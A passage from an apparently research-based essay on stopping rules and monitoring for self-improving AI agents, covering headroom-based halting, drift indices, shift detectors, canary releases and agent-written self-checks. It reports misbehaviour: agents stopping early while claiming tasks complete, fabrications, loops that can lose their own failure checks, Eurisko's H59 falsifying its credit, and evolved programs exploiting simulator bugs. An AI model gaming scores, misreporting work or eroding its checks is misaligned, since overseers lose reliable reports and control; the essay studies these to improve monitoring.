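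The method also assumes that low improvement, once it has begun, persists. If it does, an alarm that correctly detects low improvement can't stop a run that would have gone on to make worthwhile gains. The assumption seems to have held on SearchQA, where 36 further rounds brought no better result on unseen questions. It would fail for a search like the one in *Organon* that set a record after 41 candidates without meaningful progress, or for any run in which a change that brings little gain at first makes a larger one possible much later. The betting test measures only how strong the evidence is that gains have stopped, so the operator has to make an assumption about whether they will resume.

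### Dry spells and headroom

The decision also depends on how large the next gain would be. *Long-Horizon Scaling* (Zheng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) studied this in two collections of long agent runs. AutoLab has 36 research-engineering tasks with budgets of 2 to 12 hours, and the paper analysed 665 runs by seven models. FrontierSWE has 34 software tasks with a limit of 20 hours, and its public records cover 1,517 runs by nine models, 724 of them with every intermediate score. The agents improve a piece of work, such as a program for a graphics chip, rather than themselves. Like self-editing agents, though, they propose a change, get a score and keep the best version, so the decision to stop is similar.

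A simple comparison of stalled and successful runs would mislead, because hard tasks produce more stalls. *Continue or Restart?* (Srinivasan, Li and colleagues, 2026) shows how large this problem can be, using 147,002 recorded attempts by coding agents to repair software. After 20,000 tokens, a model based on the agent's early actions and the task description ranked a randomly chosen success above a randomly chosen failure 61 per cent of the time. When both attempts were at the same task, it did so about 50 per cent of the time, no better than chance, so its predictions mostly reflected differences between tasks.

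Zheng and colleagues therefore compared runs of the same model on the same task at the same point in the time budget. The longer a run had gone without improving, the less likely it was to improve in the next step. Each doubling of that time multiplied the odds of a new best score by 0.74 on FrontierSWE and by 0.92 on AutoLab, though the AutoLab effect was too small to be certain. A longer time without improvement did not predict a smaller improvement when one came.

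Headroom did predict the size of the next improvement. Siblings share a reachable level, so a run ten points behind its sibling has ten more points of headroom. Its next improvement was 6.5 points larger on AutoLab and 8.7 points larger on FrontierSWE. Over the next tenth of the budget, it gained 2.4 more points than its sibling on AutoLab and 3.0 more on FrontierSWE. In one pair of siblings on AutoLab, both runs had gone about a tenth of the budget without improving. The run at 65 points later gained 22.7 points, while the run at 91 gained 1.0.

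The researchers turned this into a stopping rule. Let π(x) be the chance of a new best score in the next step after a dry spell of length x, μ(g) the expected size of the improvement with headroom g, and c the cost of a step in points. Running one more step brings an expected net gain of

π(x)μ(g) − c.

Suppose a step is worth running only if its expected gain is more than 0.3 points. Suppose also that an improvement gains half the headroom on average, and that the chance of one is 10 per cent just after an improvement but 5 per cent after a long stretch without one. With 40 points of headroom, a run should continue even after a long stretch without improvement, because its expected gain is still 5 per cent of 20 points, or 1.0 point per step. With 4 points of headroom, even a run that has just improved should stop, because its expected gain is only 0.2 points per step. The time since the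 last improvement can change the decision only when headroom is between 6 and 12 points.

Zheng and colleagues prove the general version of this result under two assumptions. The first is that the chance of improvement doesn't rise with elapsed time or with the time since the last improvement. The second is that the expected improvement doesn't shrink as headroom grows. Headroom can only fall, because the best score never drops. So once a step isn't worth its cost even at the most favourable chance of improvement, no later step will be either. Using estimates from other models' runs, the researchers found that ignoring the time since the last improvement would have left the decision unchanged at 80 per cent of steps on AutoLab and 72 per cent on FrontierSWE.

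A patience rule halts a run after a set time without improvement, regardless of its headroom. In the example, it would halt the stalled run with 40 points of headroom and give up at least 0.7 points. The loss is greatest for runs with the most headroom, and patience rules tend to halt these runs because the stalled run is usually behind its siblings.

### Replaying the decision

Both benchmarks record scores and times during a run, so Zheng and colleagues could replay other rules on the same records. To halt a run, they cut off its record at that point. To restart it, they continued with the record of a sibling. The scores below are out of 100:

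| Rule | Compared with | AutoLab | FrontierSWE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restart when the agent quits early | A single run with the same time limit | +4.4 | +3.5 |
| Also restart after a dry spell of 20% of the budget | Restarting only when the agent quits | −4.6 | −11.5 |
| Halt when expected gain, based on headroom, is too low | Best simple rule using the same time | +5.9 | +5.4 |
| Halt when expected gain, based on the dry spell, is too low | Best simple rule using the same time | +2.6 | +1.2 |

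The first rule works by using time the agents left unused. About two-thirds of AutoLab runs ended because the agent stopped, usually soon after submitting work and usually with a claim that the task was complete. Siblings with similar scores that kept working gained another 4.8 points on AutoLab and 7.2 on FrontierSWE by the deadline. An agent's decision to stop is therefore weak evidence that no further improvement is possible.

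The last two rows use the same controller with different information. At regular intervals, the controller looks up how much other models' runs gained from a similar position and stops the run if the expected gain per unit of time is below a set threshold. Results are compared at an average of half the time budget. Adding the dry spell to headroom improved the result by about half a point, well within the margin of error. On AutoLab, the headroom rule helped most with DeepSeek V4 Pro (14.2 points), which tends to run until the deadline, and did little for Claude, GPT and Gemini models that often stop early. A self-improving loop with a fixed budget never stops on its own, so in this respect it resembles the models that run until the deadline.

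All the restart results depend on keeping the best version from any attempt. When the researchers returned the final state of the last attempt instead, restarting scored about eight points lower than a single run. They also note that replay assumes an agent would behave the same way under a shorter time limit, and that it can't show what an agent that quit would have done if told to continue.

Restarting after a stall can still be the right choice. In *ROAR*, Lin, Ramani and colleagues (2026) pooled 928 runs in which language models search for better programs. They used the statistician's rule of three to test the intuition that a stalled run is worth continuing. Under this rule, after k failures in a row, the chance of success per attempt is probably no more than 3/k. If it were 3/k, at least one of the next k/3 attempts would succeed about 63 per cent of the time. In most cases, the runs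 improved within that many attempts less than 15 per cent of the time, and after longer stalls only about 4 per cent. Every ten further attempts without improvement cut the odds of escaping the stall by 9 per cent.

Lin and colleagues then used past runs of each configuration to choose how long to wait before restarting. On a shape-packing problem, this raised the final score by 18.9 points compared with a single run with the same number of attempts (95 per cent interval 11.6 to 25.6). On a knapsack problem, the gain was 16.9 points, but the interval was −1.0 to 33.6.

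The difference from Zheng and colleagues' results probably comes from what a restart replaces. On the knapsack problem, runs tended to end either near 0 or above 99, so a run stalled near 0 had a lot of room to improve but was unlikely to do so, while a fresh run had a good chance of starting on a better path. But in the longer AutoLab and FrontierSWE runs, a restart discards hours of useful work. Srinivasan and colleagues found the same in software repair, where uninterrupted runs solved more tasks at lower cost than restarted ones in 216 of 224 combinations of model, budget and threshold.

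A waiting time that works on one problem may fail on another. In Lin and colleagues' data, the best waiting time ranged from 2 to 22 attempts, even between configurations working on the same problem. An operator without a record of similar runs has no good way to choose a waiting time.

Some systems respond to a stall by changing how they search. *ExpEvolve* (2026) describes a program search that changes its strategy when its best score has stayed flat for several generations, and returns to the old strategy once the score improves. This makes sense because a stall is evidence that the current strategy is unlikely to succeed soon, and trying another sacrifices less than abandoning the run.

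### Headroom without a known ceiling

Zheng and colleagues' controller sets the reachable level at the 75th percentile of other models' final scores on the same task. Such scores exist for benchmarks tested on many models, but a company running a new self-improving system on its own task usually doesn't have them.

The controller can instead use the highest score the grader can give as its reference. With this reference and gains estimated from other tasks, it still beat the simple rules by 2.4 points on AutoLab. On FrontierSWE, its advantage was 0.6 points and not significant, because scores there are far below the maximum. If no run has come near 100, the distance to 100 does little to predict how much a run will improve in the next few hours.

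An operator can also set a target score. *PACEvolve* (2026) measures progress as the share of the remaining gap to the target that the search closes, so going from 20 points below the target to 18 counts the same as going from 2 points below to 1.8. When progress falls below a threshold, the search backtracks instead of stopping. Measuring relative progress and measuring absolute gain can lead to opposite decisions. Going from 2 points below the target to 1.8 is good progress by the relative measure, but it gains only 0.2 points, which may not justify another round.

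Earlier runs of the same loop are probably the most practical basis for estimating what score is reachable, since an operator can start several short runs and see how far they get. The scores they reach are achievable, but they may underestimate what is possible. If all the runs share a weakness, such as a proposer that never generates a certain kind of edit, they will all stall at the same score well before the limit.

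A reference taken from past results is least useful for a run that passes it. The run's headroom is zero or negative, so the controller predicts little further gain. That prediction was mostly right on the two benchmarks, where runs above the 75th percentile gained only 0.8 points on AutoLab and 1.6 on FrontierSWE over the next tenth of the budget. But a system built to find results nobody has reached before will spend its most valuable hours above any such reference.

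Headroom also can't distinguish run A from run B in the example of the six scores. Both had a best score of 62 after round 6, so if earlier runs had reached 75, both would have 13 points of headroom, even though only one recovers. Headroom does estimate how much a recovery would gain. If earlier runs had never passed 63, the operator could halt both runs and lose at most about a point, unless one of them was about to set a record.

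### Distance from the starting point

A third group of rules measures how much the system's output has changed. Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues (2026), in *SAHOO*, describe a set of safeguards built around a Goal Drift Index. In their experiments, the model Qwen3-8B answered a task, received feedback and answered again for up to 20 cycles. The index compares the current answers with those of the first version and combines four differences:

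| Part of the index | What it compares | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic | Meaning, by the distance between embeddings | 0.38 |
| Distributional | The spread of recent answers | 0.29 |
| Structural | Length, number of lines, lists and blocks of code | 0.21 |
| Lexical | How often each word occurs | 0.12 |

The process stops when the index exceeds 0.44. The researchers chose the weights and the threshold to match human judgements of drift on a small calibration set. The process also stops if quality changes by less than 0.01 for three cycles, a fall in quality looks too likely, an answer satisfies none of its explicit constraints, or the process reaches the cycle limit.

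The index is a poor guide to whether a change is good. Its semantic part is half of one minus the cosine similarity of the two embeddings, and has a weight of 0.38. Two unrelated texts have a similarity of about 0, so replacing an answer with one on an unrelated subject adds about 0.5 × 0.38 = 0.19. The structural part reaches its maximum when every feature at least doubles, which adds 0.21. A longer answer with more lists can therefore raise the index about as much as an answer on an unrelated subject.

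Sahoo and colleagues tested the safeguards on 63 tasks in each of three areas:

| | Programming | Mathematics | Truthfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Improvement in quality | 18.3% | 16.8% | 3.8% |
| Average drift index | 0.320 | 0.330 | 0.354 |
| Constraint violations | 0 | 0 | 170 |

All the violations occurred on the truthfulness tasks, and more than half were fabrications. The average index on those tasks was well below the threshold and only 0.024 higher than on the mathematics tasks, with a standard deviation of about 0.12 for both. Separate constraint checks found the violations, and the index would have given little warning of them. The index also rose in all three areas during the first few cycles, when programming and mathematics were improving efficiently.

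Sahoo and colleagues ran no comparison without the safeguards, so the gains don't show that the safeguards prevented harm. The paper also gives two different figures for the share of tasks that converged (27.5 and 91.5 per cent) and two for the size of the calibration set (6 and 18 tasks). The researchers acknowledge that the index measures departure from a first version that may itself behave badly. In that case, a large distance could be an improvement.

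Distance can still help detect some failures that don't lower the score. If an agent learned to answer "A" without reasoning, its answers would suddenly become much shorter and differ in meaning, and the index would probably jump while accuracy rose. But the index might jump as much if an agent that had been guessing learned to reason step by step. A jump is therefore a good reason to read some of the answers, but not enough to justify halting the run.

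Measuring change in a direction the operator cares about is more informative than calculating a general drift index. An index calculated on ordinary programming tasks might have missed the fall in refusals that Shao and colleagues found in their coding agent. An index calculated on harmful requests would probably have risen, but it would also have risen if the agent had begun to refuse more clearly, whereas the refusal rate distinguishes the two cases.

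### Distance from the previous draft

Shrivastava (2026), in *Semantic Early-Stopping for Iterative LLM Agent Loops*, measures the change between successive drafts in a loop where one model writes an answer, another criticises it and the first revises it, for up to six rounds. The loop stops when the cosine distance between successive drafts stays below 0.06 for two rounds in a row. Requiring two rounds prevents the loop from stopping at a single small revision between larger ones.

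On 60 questions from HotpotQA, which requires combining facts from several documents, this rule used 38 per cent fewer tokens than running all six rounds. The quality score, on a scale from 0 to 1, fell by 0.004, far less than the noise in the measurement, but the test was too small to show that the true loss was below 0.02, the limit chosen in advance. A fuller version of the rule, which also had a model judge the quality of each draft, stopped sooner but used 129 per cent more tokens than the full six rounds, because judging the drafts took more tokens than stopping early saved.

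Returning the first draft used the fewest tokens of any policy. It saved 86 per cent of the tokens, and its quality score was 0.030 higher than after six rounds, though this difference could be chance. Because revision brought no measurable benefit on these questions, the experiment can't show whether the rule would halt a productive run too early.

Shrivastava also calculated the gain from a perfect choice of round. Picking the highest-scoring draft for each question raised the average score by 0.115 compared with running all six rounds, and no practical rule came close. Part of this gain must be the winner's curse, because the same noisy scores were used to pick the drafts and to measure their quality. Scoring the chosen drafts again with a separate judge would show how much of the gain is real.

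A small distance between versions of a self-editing agent means that the loop has settled, but the version it settled on may be good or bad. A large distance doesn't mean progress either. The small models in ZayxShawn's churn experiment kept accepting changes without improving, and if each change altered their answers noticeably, a rule based on distance would have let them continue. With slow drift, the rule could stop a run too early. Ten successive changes of 0.05 can move a system far from its first version, but each is below the 0.06 threshold, so the rule would halt the run after the second. Halting would be correct if the changes were eroding a safeguard, but a mistake if they were steady improvements.

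## Monitoring of deployed systems: harmless and harmful change

Once a system is in use, its operator no longer chooses the tasks it receives, and may not learn until much later whether its answers were right. Companies that run large online services have years of experience with alarms under these conditions. Most of the changes their detectors find are harmless, so much of their work has gone into ignoring these changes without missing the few harmful ones.

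### Alarms for any change

The Drift Detection Method (DDM), which João Gama and colleagues introduced in 2004, is a standard detector for streams of predictions. It tracks a model's error rate p and its standard error s = √(p(1 − p)/n), where n is the number of predictions so far. It also stores p_min and s_min, the values of p and s when p + s was lowest. DDM gives a warning when p + s reaches p_min + 2s_min and declares drift at p_min + 3s_min. The operator then usually retrains the model on the examples that arrived since the warning.

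Suppose a model makes errors on 10 per cent of its first 1,000 predictions and on 20 per cent after that. The standard error at the change is about 0.95 points, so DDM declares drift when p + s reaches 12.8 per cent, after about 240 more predictions. But the longer the model has run, the smaller the rise that triggers an alarm. After 100,000 predictions, an overall error rate of 10.2 per cent triggers one, although few operators would retrain a model over 0.2 points. DDM also applies the same threshold, a fixed number of standard errors, after every prediction, so repeated looks increase the chance of a false alarm.

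ADWIN (adaptive windowing), which Albert Bifet and Ricard Gavaldà published in 2007, needs no fixed starting point. It keeps a window of recent measurements and tries many ways of splitting it into an older and a newer part. If the two averages differ by more than

ε = √(ln(4n/δ) / 2m), where 1/m = 1/n₀ + 1/n₁,

it reports a change and discards the older part. Here n₀ and n₁ are the sizes of the two parts, n is their sum, and δ sets the tolerance for false alarms. With δ = 0.05 and two halves of 500 measurements, the averages must differ by 15 points. With halves of 50,000, a difference of 1.8 points is enough. ADWIN reacts to rises and falls alike, so it would also flag large improvements.

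An operator who applies such a detector to a model's inputs will get alarms unrelated to the model's performance. Podkopaev and Ramdas give an example with two easily separated classes. The share of one class falls from 70 to 30 per cent, a large change in the data, but a model that separates the classes well stays accurate.

People also can't reliably judge by eye which changes matter. Podkopaev and Ramdas trained a network on clean handwritten digits, then gave it digits that were blurred, shifted sideways or crossed by a zigzag line. They thought the shift looked least serious, but it was the only change that consistently harmed the network's performance. In a test with photographs, only the densest of three levels of artificial fog consistently harmed performance.

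### Testing for harm

Podkopaev and Ramdas's test ignores such harmless changes because it looks only for a rise in risk (average loss) beyond a set tolerance. Before release, the operator measures the risk on held-out examples and calculates an upper confidence bound U. After release, the operator updates a lower bound Lₜ on the risk in production as each true answer arrives. The alarm sounds when

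Lₜ > U + tolerance.

The lower bound is valid at all times simultaneously, so the operator can check it after every example. If the rise in risk is within the tolerance, a false alarm can occur only if at least one of the bounds is wrong. Giving each bound a 2.5 per cent chance of ever being wrong therefore limits the chance of any false alarm to 5 per cent.

In their simulations with 1,000 held-out examples, the upper bound was about 2.5 points above the measured risk. If a model's measured error rate is 10 per cent and the tolerance is 5 points, the alarm sounds only when the lower bound on the error rate in deployment passes 17.5 per cent. If the true rate rises to 25 per cent, the alarm will sound once the lower bound is within 7.5 points of it. If the true rate rises to 16 per cent, the alarm will probably never sound, although the rise exceeds the tolerance. Using more held-out examples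 brings the upper bound closer to the measured risk, so the alarm misses fewer such rises.

The test makes few assumptions about how the data change, but the loss must have a known maximum, and someone must supply the true answers. Late answers delay the alarm, and in lending or medicine they can take months or years to arrive.

### Few true answers, or none

*Sequential Harmful Shift Detection Without Labels* (Amoukou, Bewley and colleagues, 2024) uses a second model, in place of the true answers, to estimate from each input how large the first model's error is. The method uses a cutoff, chosen on labelled examples so that most inputs with estimates above it have large errors. In production, the monitor tracks the share of inputs with estimates above the cutoff and raises an alarm if that share rises too far.

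The second model only needs to rank most inputs correctly. In tests on data such as house prices and bicycle rentals, it explained less than 30 per cent of the variation in errors. Even so, at most 20 per cent of the inputs above the cutoff were wrongly flagged in the labelled data. In simulated production, the share was almost always less than 25 per cent. The cutoff flagged between 40 and 90 per cent of the inputs with large errors.

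The limit on false alarms depends on the assumption that, on average over the time since release, the share of inputs that have small errors but fall above the cutoff is no higher than in the labelled data. Nobody can check this assumption without true answers. Amoukou and colleagues found only small violations in realistic tests and don't claim that the assumption always holds.

The method has a more basic weakness when the system is self-improving, because the second model receives only the inputs. If a new version of the system gives worse answers to the same questions, the monitor's count of likely errors doesn't change. If a new version has learned to handle inputs that used to be difficult, the monitor still counts them as likely errors, and a rise in their number could cause a false alarm.

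*Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (Zhang, Cai and colleagues, 2026) avoids the untestable assumption by requiring a few true labels in every round. A model, such as a language model acting as a judge, labels many cases, and the method uses the true labels to correct the model's bias. Suppose the judge finds errors in 9 per cent of 1,000 answers that people haven't checked. People then check another 50 answers and find errors in six (12 per cent), while the judge finds errors in only four (8 per cent). The judge's rate on those 50 answers is four percentage points too low, so the estimated error rate is 9 + 4 = 13 per cent.

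The estimate is right on average however bad the judge is, because the correction removes the judge's bias. A poor judge makes the estimate noisier, which delays the alarm but does not raise the guaranteed limit on false alarms. Zhang and colleagues therefore let the operator reduce the judge's weight based on earlier rounds. The checked answers must be a random sample from the same round as the unchecked ones.

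This suits a self-improving system better, because each round's correction comes from the version in use at the time. It should hold even if a new version learns to write answers that the judge overrates, as long as the system can't influence the people who check the sample or predict which answers they'll check.

### Releasing a version to a few users first

All these methods compare the present with the past, so they can't show whether the system or its surroundings caused a decline. Software companies often avoid this problem by releasing new versions in stages. In a canary test, a small random group of users gets the new version while a control group keeps the old one. If the new version does worse, the company halts the release and restores the old version, as *Anytime-Valid Linear Models and Regression Adjusted Causal Inference in Randomized Experiments* (2022) describes.

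Because the two versions run at the same time, a busy evening or a network fault affects both groups. Random assignment makes the groups similar on average, so a lasting difference between them is evidence of the new version's effect.

*Rapid Regression Detection in Software Deployments through Sequential Testing* (Lindon, Sanden and Shirikian, 2022) describes how Netflix made such tests safe to check continuously. Its developers had been repeatedly applying tests that are valid only when applied once. In 100 simulations with no difference between the versions, checking after every new pair of observations gave 64 false alarms with one common test, 57 with another, and none with the new sequential test.

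The test also detected problems quickly. When a bug stopped playback on some devices, the test detected the drop in successful starts after 11 seconds. In another release, videos took slightly longer to start, and the test detected this after about 65 seconds. Netflix's earlier approach would have taken 30 minutes or more in both cases.

The test compares the whole distribution of measurements rather than only the average. A new version can leave the average start time unchanged while making the slowest starts slower, and users with poor connections would suffer most.

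A canary test also needs a way to end when nothing is wrong. The developer sets a tolerance, and the test ends in a pass once the data give enough confidence that any difference between the new and old versions is smaller than that tolerance. Until then, the result is inconclusive.

The speed depends on Netflix's enormous traffic. By the formula that Lindon and colleagues use, with a 5 per cent limit on false alarms and 100,000 observations per group, the share of measurements below some value must differ between the two groups by about 1.8 percentage points for the test to detect a change. With 100 observations per group, the difference must be about 55 points. A test designed only for success rates would need less data, but it still wouldn't give answers in seconds for an agent that handles 100 tasks per round.

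Lindon and colleagues report a strong concern about small losses that add up from one version to the next. An operator could guard against this buildup by keeping a small group of users on a much older version for comparison. Short tests also miss damage that appears only later, as with the customer-service agent that came to favour refunds.

Amazon Web Services' guidance *AGENTREL05-BP02 Facilitate reliable adaptation through evaluation-driven improvement cycles* also advises operators of agents to test changes to prompts and settings offline and then release them gradually. It warns against letting agents modify themselves while in use, because noisy feedback can make them worse and a bad automatic update can reach every copy at once.

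### Four million change points and 217 reports

Small losses of performance can pass a canary test, so large companies also monitor their software after release. *FBDetect* (Yoon, Wang and colleagues, 2024) describes the system that Meta uses to find code changes that waste computing power. The system tracks about 800,000 series of measurements and can detect an increase of 0.005 per cent in a service's processor use, which is expensive across millions of servers.

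An increase equal to 0.005 per cent of a service's total processor use would be lost in the noise of that total, so FBDetect measures each subroutine separately. If the whole increase comes from a subroutine that accounts for 0.1 per cent of the total, that subroutine's use rises by 5 per cent, which is easier to detect. Tracking each kind of task separately could likewise help an operator of a self-improving agent detect small changes.

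On one of Meta's largest platforms, FBDetect's short-term detector found 3.96 million change points in a month, and the system sent developers 217 reports. A filter for changes that go away on their own, such as those caused by server failures and brief surges in traffic, removed 99.7 per cent of the change points. Other steps removed changes due to daily and weekly cycles, merged reports with the same cause, and excluded cases where developers had only moved code from one subroutine to another.

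FBDetect's filter for temporary changes mostly works by waiting. To find the smallest increases, FBDetect compares four hours of data with the previous ten days, then uses another six hours to check whether the change lasts. Some of the problems it reported still disappeared without explanation. Yoon and colleagues note that a longer wait might have filtered these out but would have delayed every other report. A stopping rule with a patience limit has the same trade-off, but a self-improving run may need many rounds to recover rather than a few hours.

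Developers gave a clear verdict on only 70 of the 217 reports, confirming 49 and rejecting 21. In 15 of the 21 false alarms, code had merely moved. They marked another 123 reports as resolved without saying whether the problem was real, and did not act on the other 24. The share of false alarms could therefore be anywhere from 10 to 77 per cent, though Yoon and colleagues think that many of the resolved reports described real problems.

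Missed failures are harder to count. FBDetect reported two of the platform's four recorded performance incidents in 2023, but developers did not act in time. The other two were outside what it monitored. In three years of incidents across the company, Yoon and colleagues found one that FBDetect's filter for moved code had wrongly discarded as harmless. The number of smaller problems that FBDetect missed is unknown.

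The database company MongoDB also leaves the final decision to people. It runs hundreds of performance tests as its developers change the code. Staff first looked for declines in graphs and later used fixed thresholds, but neither method found changes soon enough. *The Use of Change Point Detection to Identify Software Performance Regressions* (Daly, Brown and colleagues, 2020) describes the replacement, an algorithm called E-Divisive means. The algorithm finds the point in a test's history where the results before and after differ most, then shuffles the results to check whether chance could explain the difference. A person reviews the resulting list and decides which changes to investigate.

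Daly and colleagues report that the new system catches smaller declines and catches them sooner. *Creating a Virtuous Cycle in Performance Testing at MongoDB* (2021) also calls it a large improvement, given the noise in both the tests and the machines that run them. According to *Evaluating Change Point Detection Methods for Software Performance Regression Analysis* (2026), MongoDB staff still sort the detected changes by hand before assigning them to developers.

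### Checks that agents write for their own programs

A self-improving agent could write its own monitoring, which would save people this work. Cao, Deng and Kersting (2026), in *Blind to What They Can Fix*, tested how well such monitoring detects failures. They had agents write programs for five kinds of task and improve them over repeated trials. The agents chose which new versions to keep by task performance alone. Each finished program then ran without the agent, so only an alarm could call the agent back to repair it.

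Some of the programs had to include checks on the assumptions behind their rules. The researchers then changed the environment while keeping the task possible, for example by altering what an action does or how a service responds. They counted a program as failing when it kept less than half of its original performance, and counted the failure as missed when a detector raised an alarm in fewer than half of the test episodes.

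They compared the programs' own checks with two outside detectors. The general monitor learned the normal ranges of many statistics from 20 ordinary runs and raised an alarm when a program left them. The outcome rule raised an alarm when an episode's successes fell below half of the program's usual average. These are the results for programs written by Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. Needless alarms are the share of changed cases in which the program still worked but the detector raised an alarm:

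| Task | Failures | Missed by own checks | Missed by outcome rule | Missed by general monitor | Needless alarms, own checks | Needless alarms, outcome rule | Needless alarms, general monitor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seaquest (arcade game) | 168 | 52% | 7% | 5% | 23% | 11% | 69% |
| Kangaroo (arcade game) | 22 | 55% | 9% | 18% | 8% | 0% | 58% |
| Adding and removing servers | 25 | 64% | 8% | 0% | 13% | 0% | 52% |
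| AppWorld (daily report from apps) | 28 | 89% | Not available | 61% | 0% | Not available | 40% |
| Craftax (survival game) | 8 | 0% | 25% | 0% | 32% | 7% | 100% |

The programs' own checks missed more than half of the failures in every task except Craftax, which had only eight failures. The general monitor missed few failures in the first three tasks but couldn't distinguish harmful changes from harmless ones. In Craftax, it also raised an alarm on 68 per cent of days when nothing had changed. The outcome rule had the best balance where a program could observe its own success, but it had an advantage because it used nearly the same threshold as the definition of failure.

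More complicated statistics did not always improve detection. On a larger set of 295 Seaquest failures, a CUSUM detector applied to task progress missed 67 per cent.

The exact percentages are uncertain because five changes accounted for 187 of those 295 failures and the programs' miss rates varied widely. When all programs written under the standard instructions were pooled, only AppWorld had a 95 per cent interval entirely above one half.

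A correct check can miss a complete failure, as happened with one program that played Seaquest. The player steers a submarine to pick up divers, and the check tested whether reaching a diver increased the number on board. After a change to the game made divers swim away, the submarine never reached one, so the check had nothing to test. The program's rescues fell from 3.6 per episode to zero without an alarm.

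Cao and colleagues found that most of the missed failures were visible in data the checks did not use. Adding 32 randomly chosen statistics to the existing checks reduced the share of missed failures to 4 per cent in Seaquest. Changing the alarm threshold on the existing checks did not produce a usable alarm.

### Telling the agent what the checks are for

The standard Seaquest instructions did not mention that the program would later run on its own. Cao and colleagues added a paragraph explaining that only a failed check could call the agent back. With this paragraph, the checks in new Codex programs missed 6 per cent of failures, compared with 69 per cent without it. False alarms rose from 6 to 10 per cent of unchanged episodes.

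All 16 programs written with this paragraph checked that rescues kept happening within a time limit, and none of the 16 written without it did. When the researchers ignored these progress checks, the programs missed 70 per cent of failures, so their other checks were no better than before.

In AppWorld, a program can't verify whether its report is correct. The standard instructions already included a statement that a failed check raises an alarm, but the added paragraph still reduced missed failures from 95 per cent to zero. The new programs requested the same information in different ways and checked whether the answers agreed. None raised an alarm on an unchanged day.

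The researchers had wrongly predicted that Codex would still miss many failures. But three open models gained little or nothing from the paragraph, and with it their checks missed 84, 87 and 100 per cent of failures in AppWorld. Other instructions also did harm. When Cao and colleagues asked Codex to record every kind of object and the range of every number in Seaquest, its monitors missed no failures but raised alarms in 99.8 per cent of unchanged episodes.

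Codex could also identify failures afterwards from unlabelled recordings of Seaquest episodes. It judged the program to be failing in 94 per cent of the episodes with harmful changes and 9 per cent of those with harmless ones. An operator could therefore use a sensitive monitor to select episodes and a capable model to judge whether the change matters, much as people at MongoDB review a list of change points. The open models were much less reliable at recognising changes.

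Codex could usually repair the failures that its checks missed. When it was called back without being told what had changed, it repaired 69 of 77 such failures in Seaquest and all 92 in the server task and AppWorld. In simulated ten-day deployments, failing Seaquest programs kept 35 per cent of their normal value if Codex was never called, 46 per cent with their own checks and 81 per cent with the general monitor. Perfect repairs would have added only one point to the result with the programs' own checks.

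### When the system and its surroundings both change

Cao and colleagues froze each program before changing its environment, so they knew what had caused a failure. In a system that keeps changing itself, a decline may come from the new version, the new conditions or both. Running an old version alongside the current one can separate these causes. Suppose a system scored 70 last month and its latest version now scores 62. If last month's version also scores about 62 on today's tasks, the tasks have probably become harder. If last month's version still scores 70, the new version is worse, and the operator can switch back.

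This comparison requires the old version to work with today's tools and data. It also can't reveal harm that both versions share, so the operator still needs a fixed limit on serious errors that applies to both versions, even when they fail equally often.

The monitor's baseline for normal behaviour also becomes outdated. The general monitor used 20 ordinary runs of each program, and a new version may behave differently because it has improved. Recording new reference runs after every change prevents needless alarms, but any damage the new version has already done then counts as normal. Outcomes are a more stable reference, because a user's need for a correct report doesn't change when the program does. The operator should measure them independently of the score the loop optimizes, or evaluator exploitation will look like success.

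A self-improving system may also edit its own checks. In Cao and colleagues' experiments, the loop selected programs only by their task performance, so a version with worse checks could replace one with better checks. This did not always happen, and in the server task the share of missed failures fell from 95 to 64 per cent over three generations. But because nothing protected the checks, a loop could still lose them in the same way as the overlapping safeguards that So and colleagues studied. An operator can keep the checks outside the loop, or deliberately cause failures in a test environment and reject any version that doesn't report them. Cao and colleagues did not test loops that select for detecting failures, so it is unknown whether agents would learn to report failures in general or only the kinds used in the test.

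## Case reports of systems that changed for the worse

Eurisko was an early self-improving system that could alter the records used to judge it. Douglas Lenat conceived it in 1976 and ran it at Stanford University. It used heuristics, which are rules of thumb such as "if an operation has often succeeded, try to generalise it". These could modify one another as well as the ideas the program was exploring. Each heuristic had a Worth, a rating of up to about 1,000 that reflected how useful it had been.

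### A rule that took credit for others' discoveries

*EURISKO* (Lenat, 1983) describes H59, one of the first heuristics the program wrote, which quickly reached a Worth of 999. The researchers were excited but could not see why it was so useful. When they watched it closely, they found that H59 added its own name to the list of discoverers whenever the program made a highly rated conjecture. According to Johnson (1984), in *Eurisko, the Computer with a Mind of its Own*, H59 performed no useful function.

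A stopping rule based on Worth would have counted H59 as one of the program's greatest successes. Switching H59 off for a while would have exposed it, because good conjectures would have kept coming at the same rate. But the heuristics could edit all of Eurisko's code, including any safeguard against this kind of cheating. Lenat eventually put a small part of the code where the rest of the program could not change it.

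Eurisko did correct some mistakes without help. It once loosened a heuristic by replacing "and" with "or" in the condition that decided when the heuristic might be relevant. The new condition was met much more often, but the heuristic was actually relevant no more often than before. Eurisko detected this, deleted the new version and wrote several heuristics against similar changes. It could do so because the faulty heuristic had left its performance records intact, whereas H59 had falsified its own.

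Another heuristic recommended deleting every heuristic that Eurisko had written. By luck, it was one of the first that Eurisko deleted, which ended the problem. If it had been deleted later, the program might have destroyed much of its useful work first.

Eurisko is best known for designing fleets that won a national war-game tournament in 1981 and again in 1982. While it ran, Lenat read through the results about every 12 hours of machine time, removed heuristics that seemed wrong or undesirable, and rewarded those he understood and liked. The fleet work took 1,300 hours of computing, so he may have done this about 100 times. He credited the victory 60 per cent to himself and 40 per cent to Eurisko, and thought the program on its own would have wasted enormous amounts of time on some errors before correcting them. The tournament results therefore can't show how Eurisko would have developed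 without him.

### Results that seemed too good

H59 attracted attention because its rating was so high, but a surprisingly good result can also be real. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) collects 32 stories from researchers who evolve programs and simulated creatures, including one in which a surprisingly good result was real and one in which it was not.

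In 1997 Robert Feldt tried to evolve software for the brakes that stop aircraft landing on a carrier. An aircraft hooks onto a cable, and the software controls the pressure that slows the cable. Feldt expected the search to take many generations, but it produced nearly perfect solutions almost immediately, even for heavy bombers. He found no fault in the evolutionary program, so he suspected the physics simulator. The evolved software was creating forces so large that the numbers overflowed, and the simulator sometimes recorded them as zero. Because the scoring rewarded low stress on the aircraft and pilot, a force of zero received a perfect score.

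Babak Hodjat's team suspected an exploit where the search had found a valid solution. They were evolving rules for a multiplexer, a device that uses some of its inputs to choose which other input to pass on, and the search found solutions that seemed to have too few rules to work. The team tested one on every possible input, expecting to find a bug in the scoring, but it gave the right answer every time. The solutions needed fewer rules because they relied on the order in which the system evaluated them.

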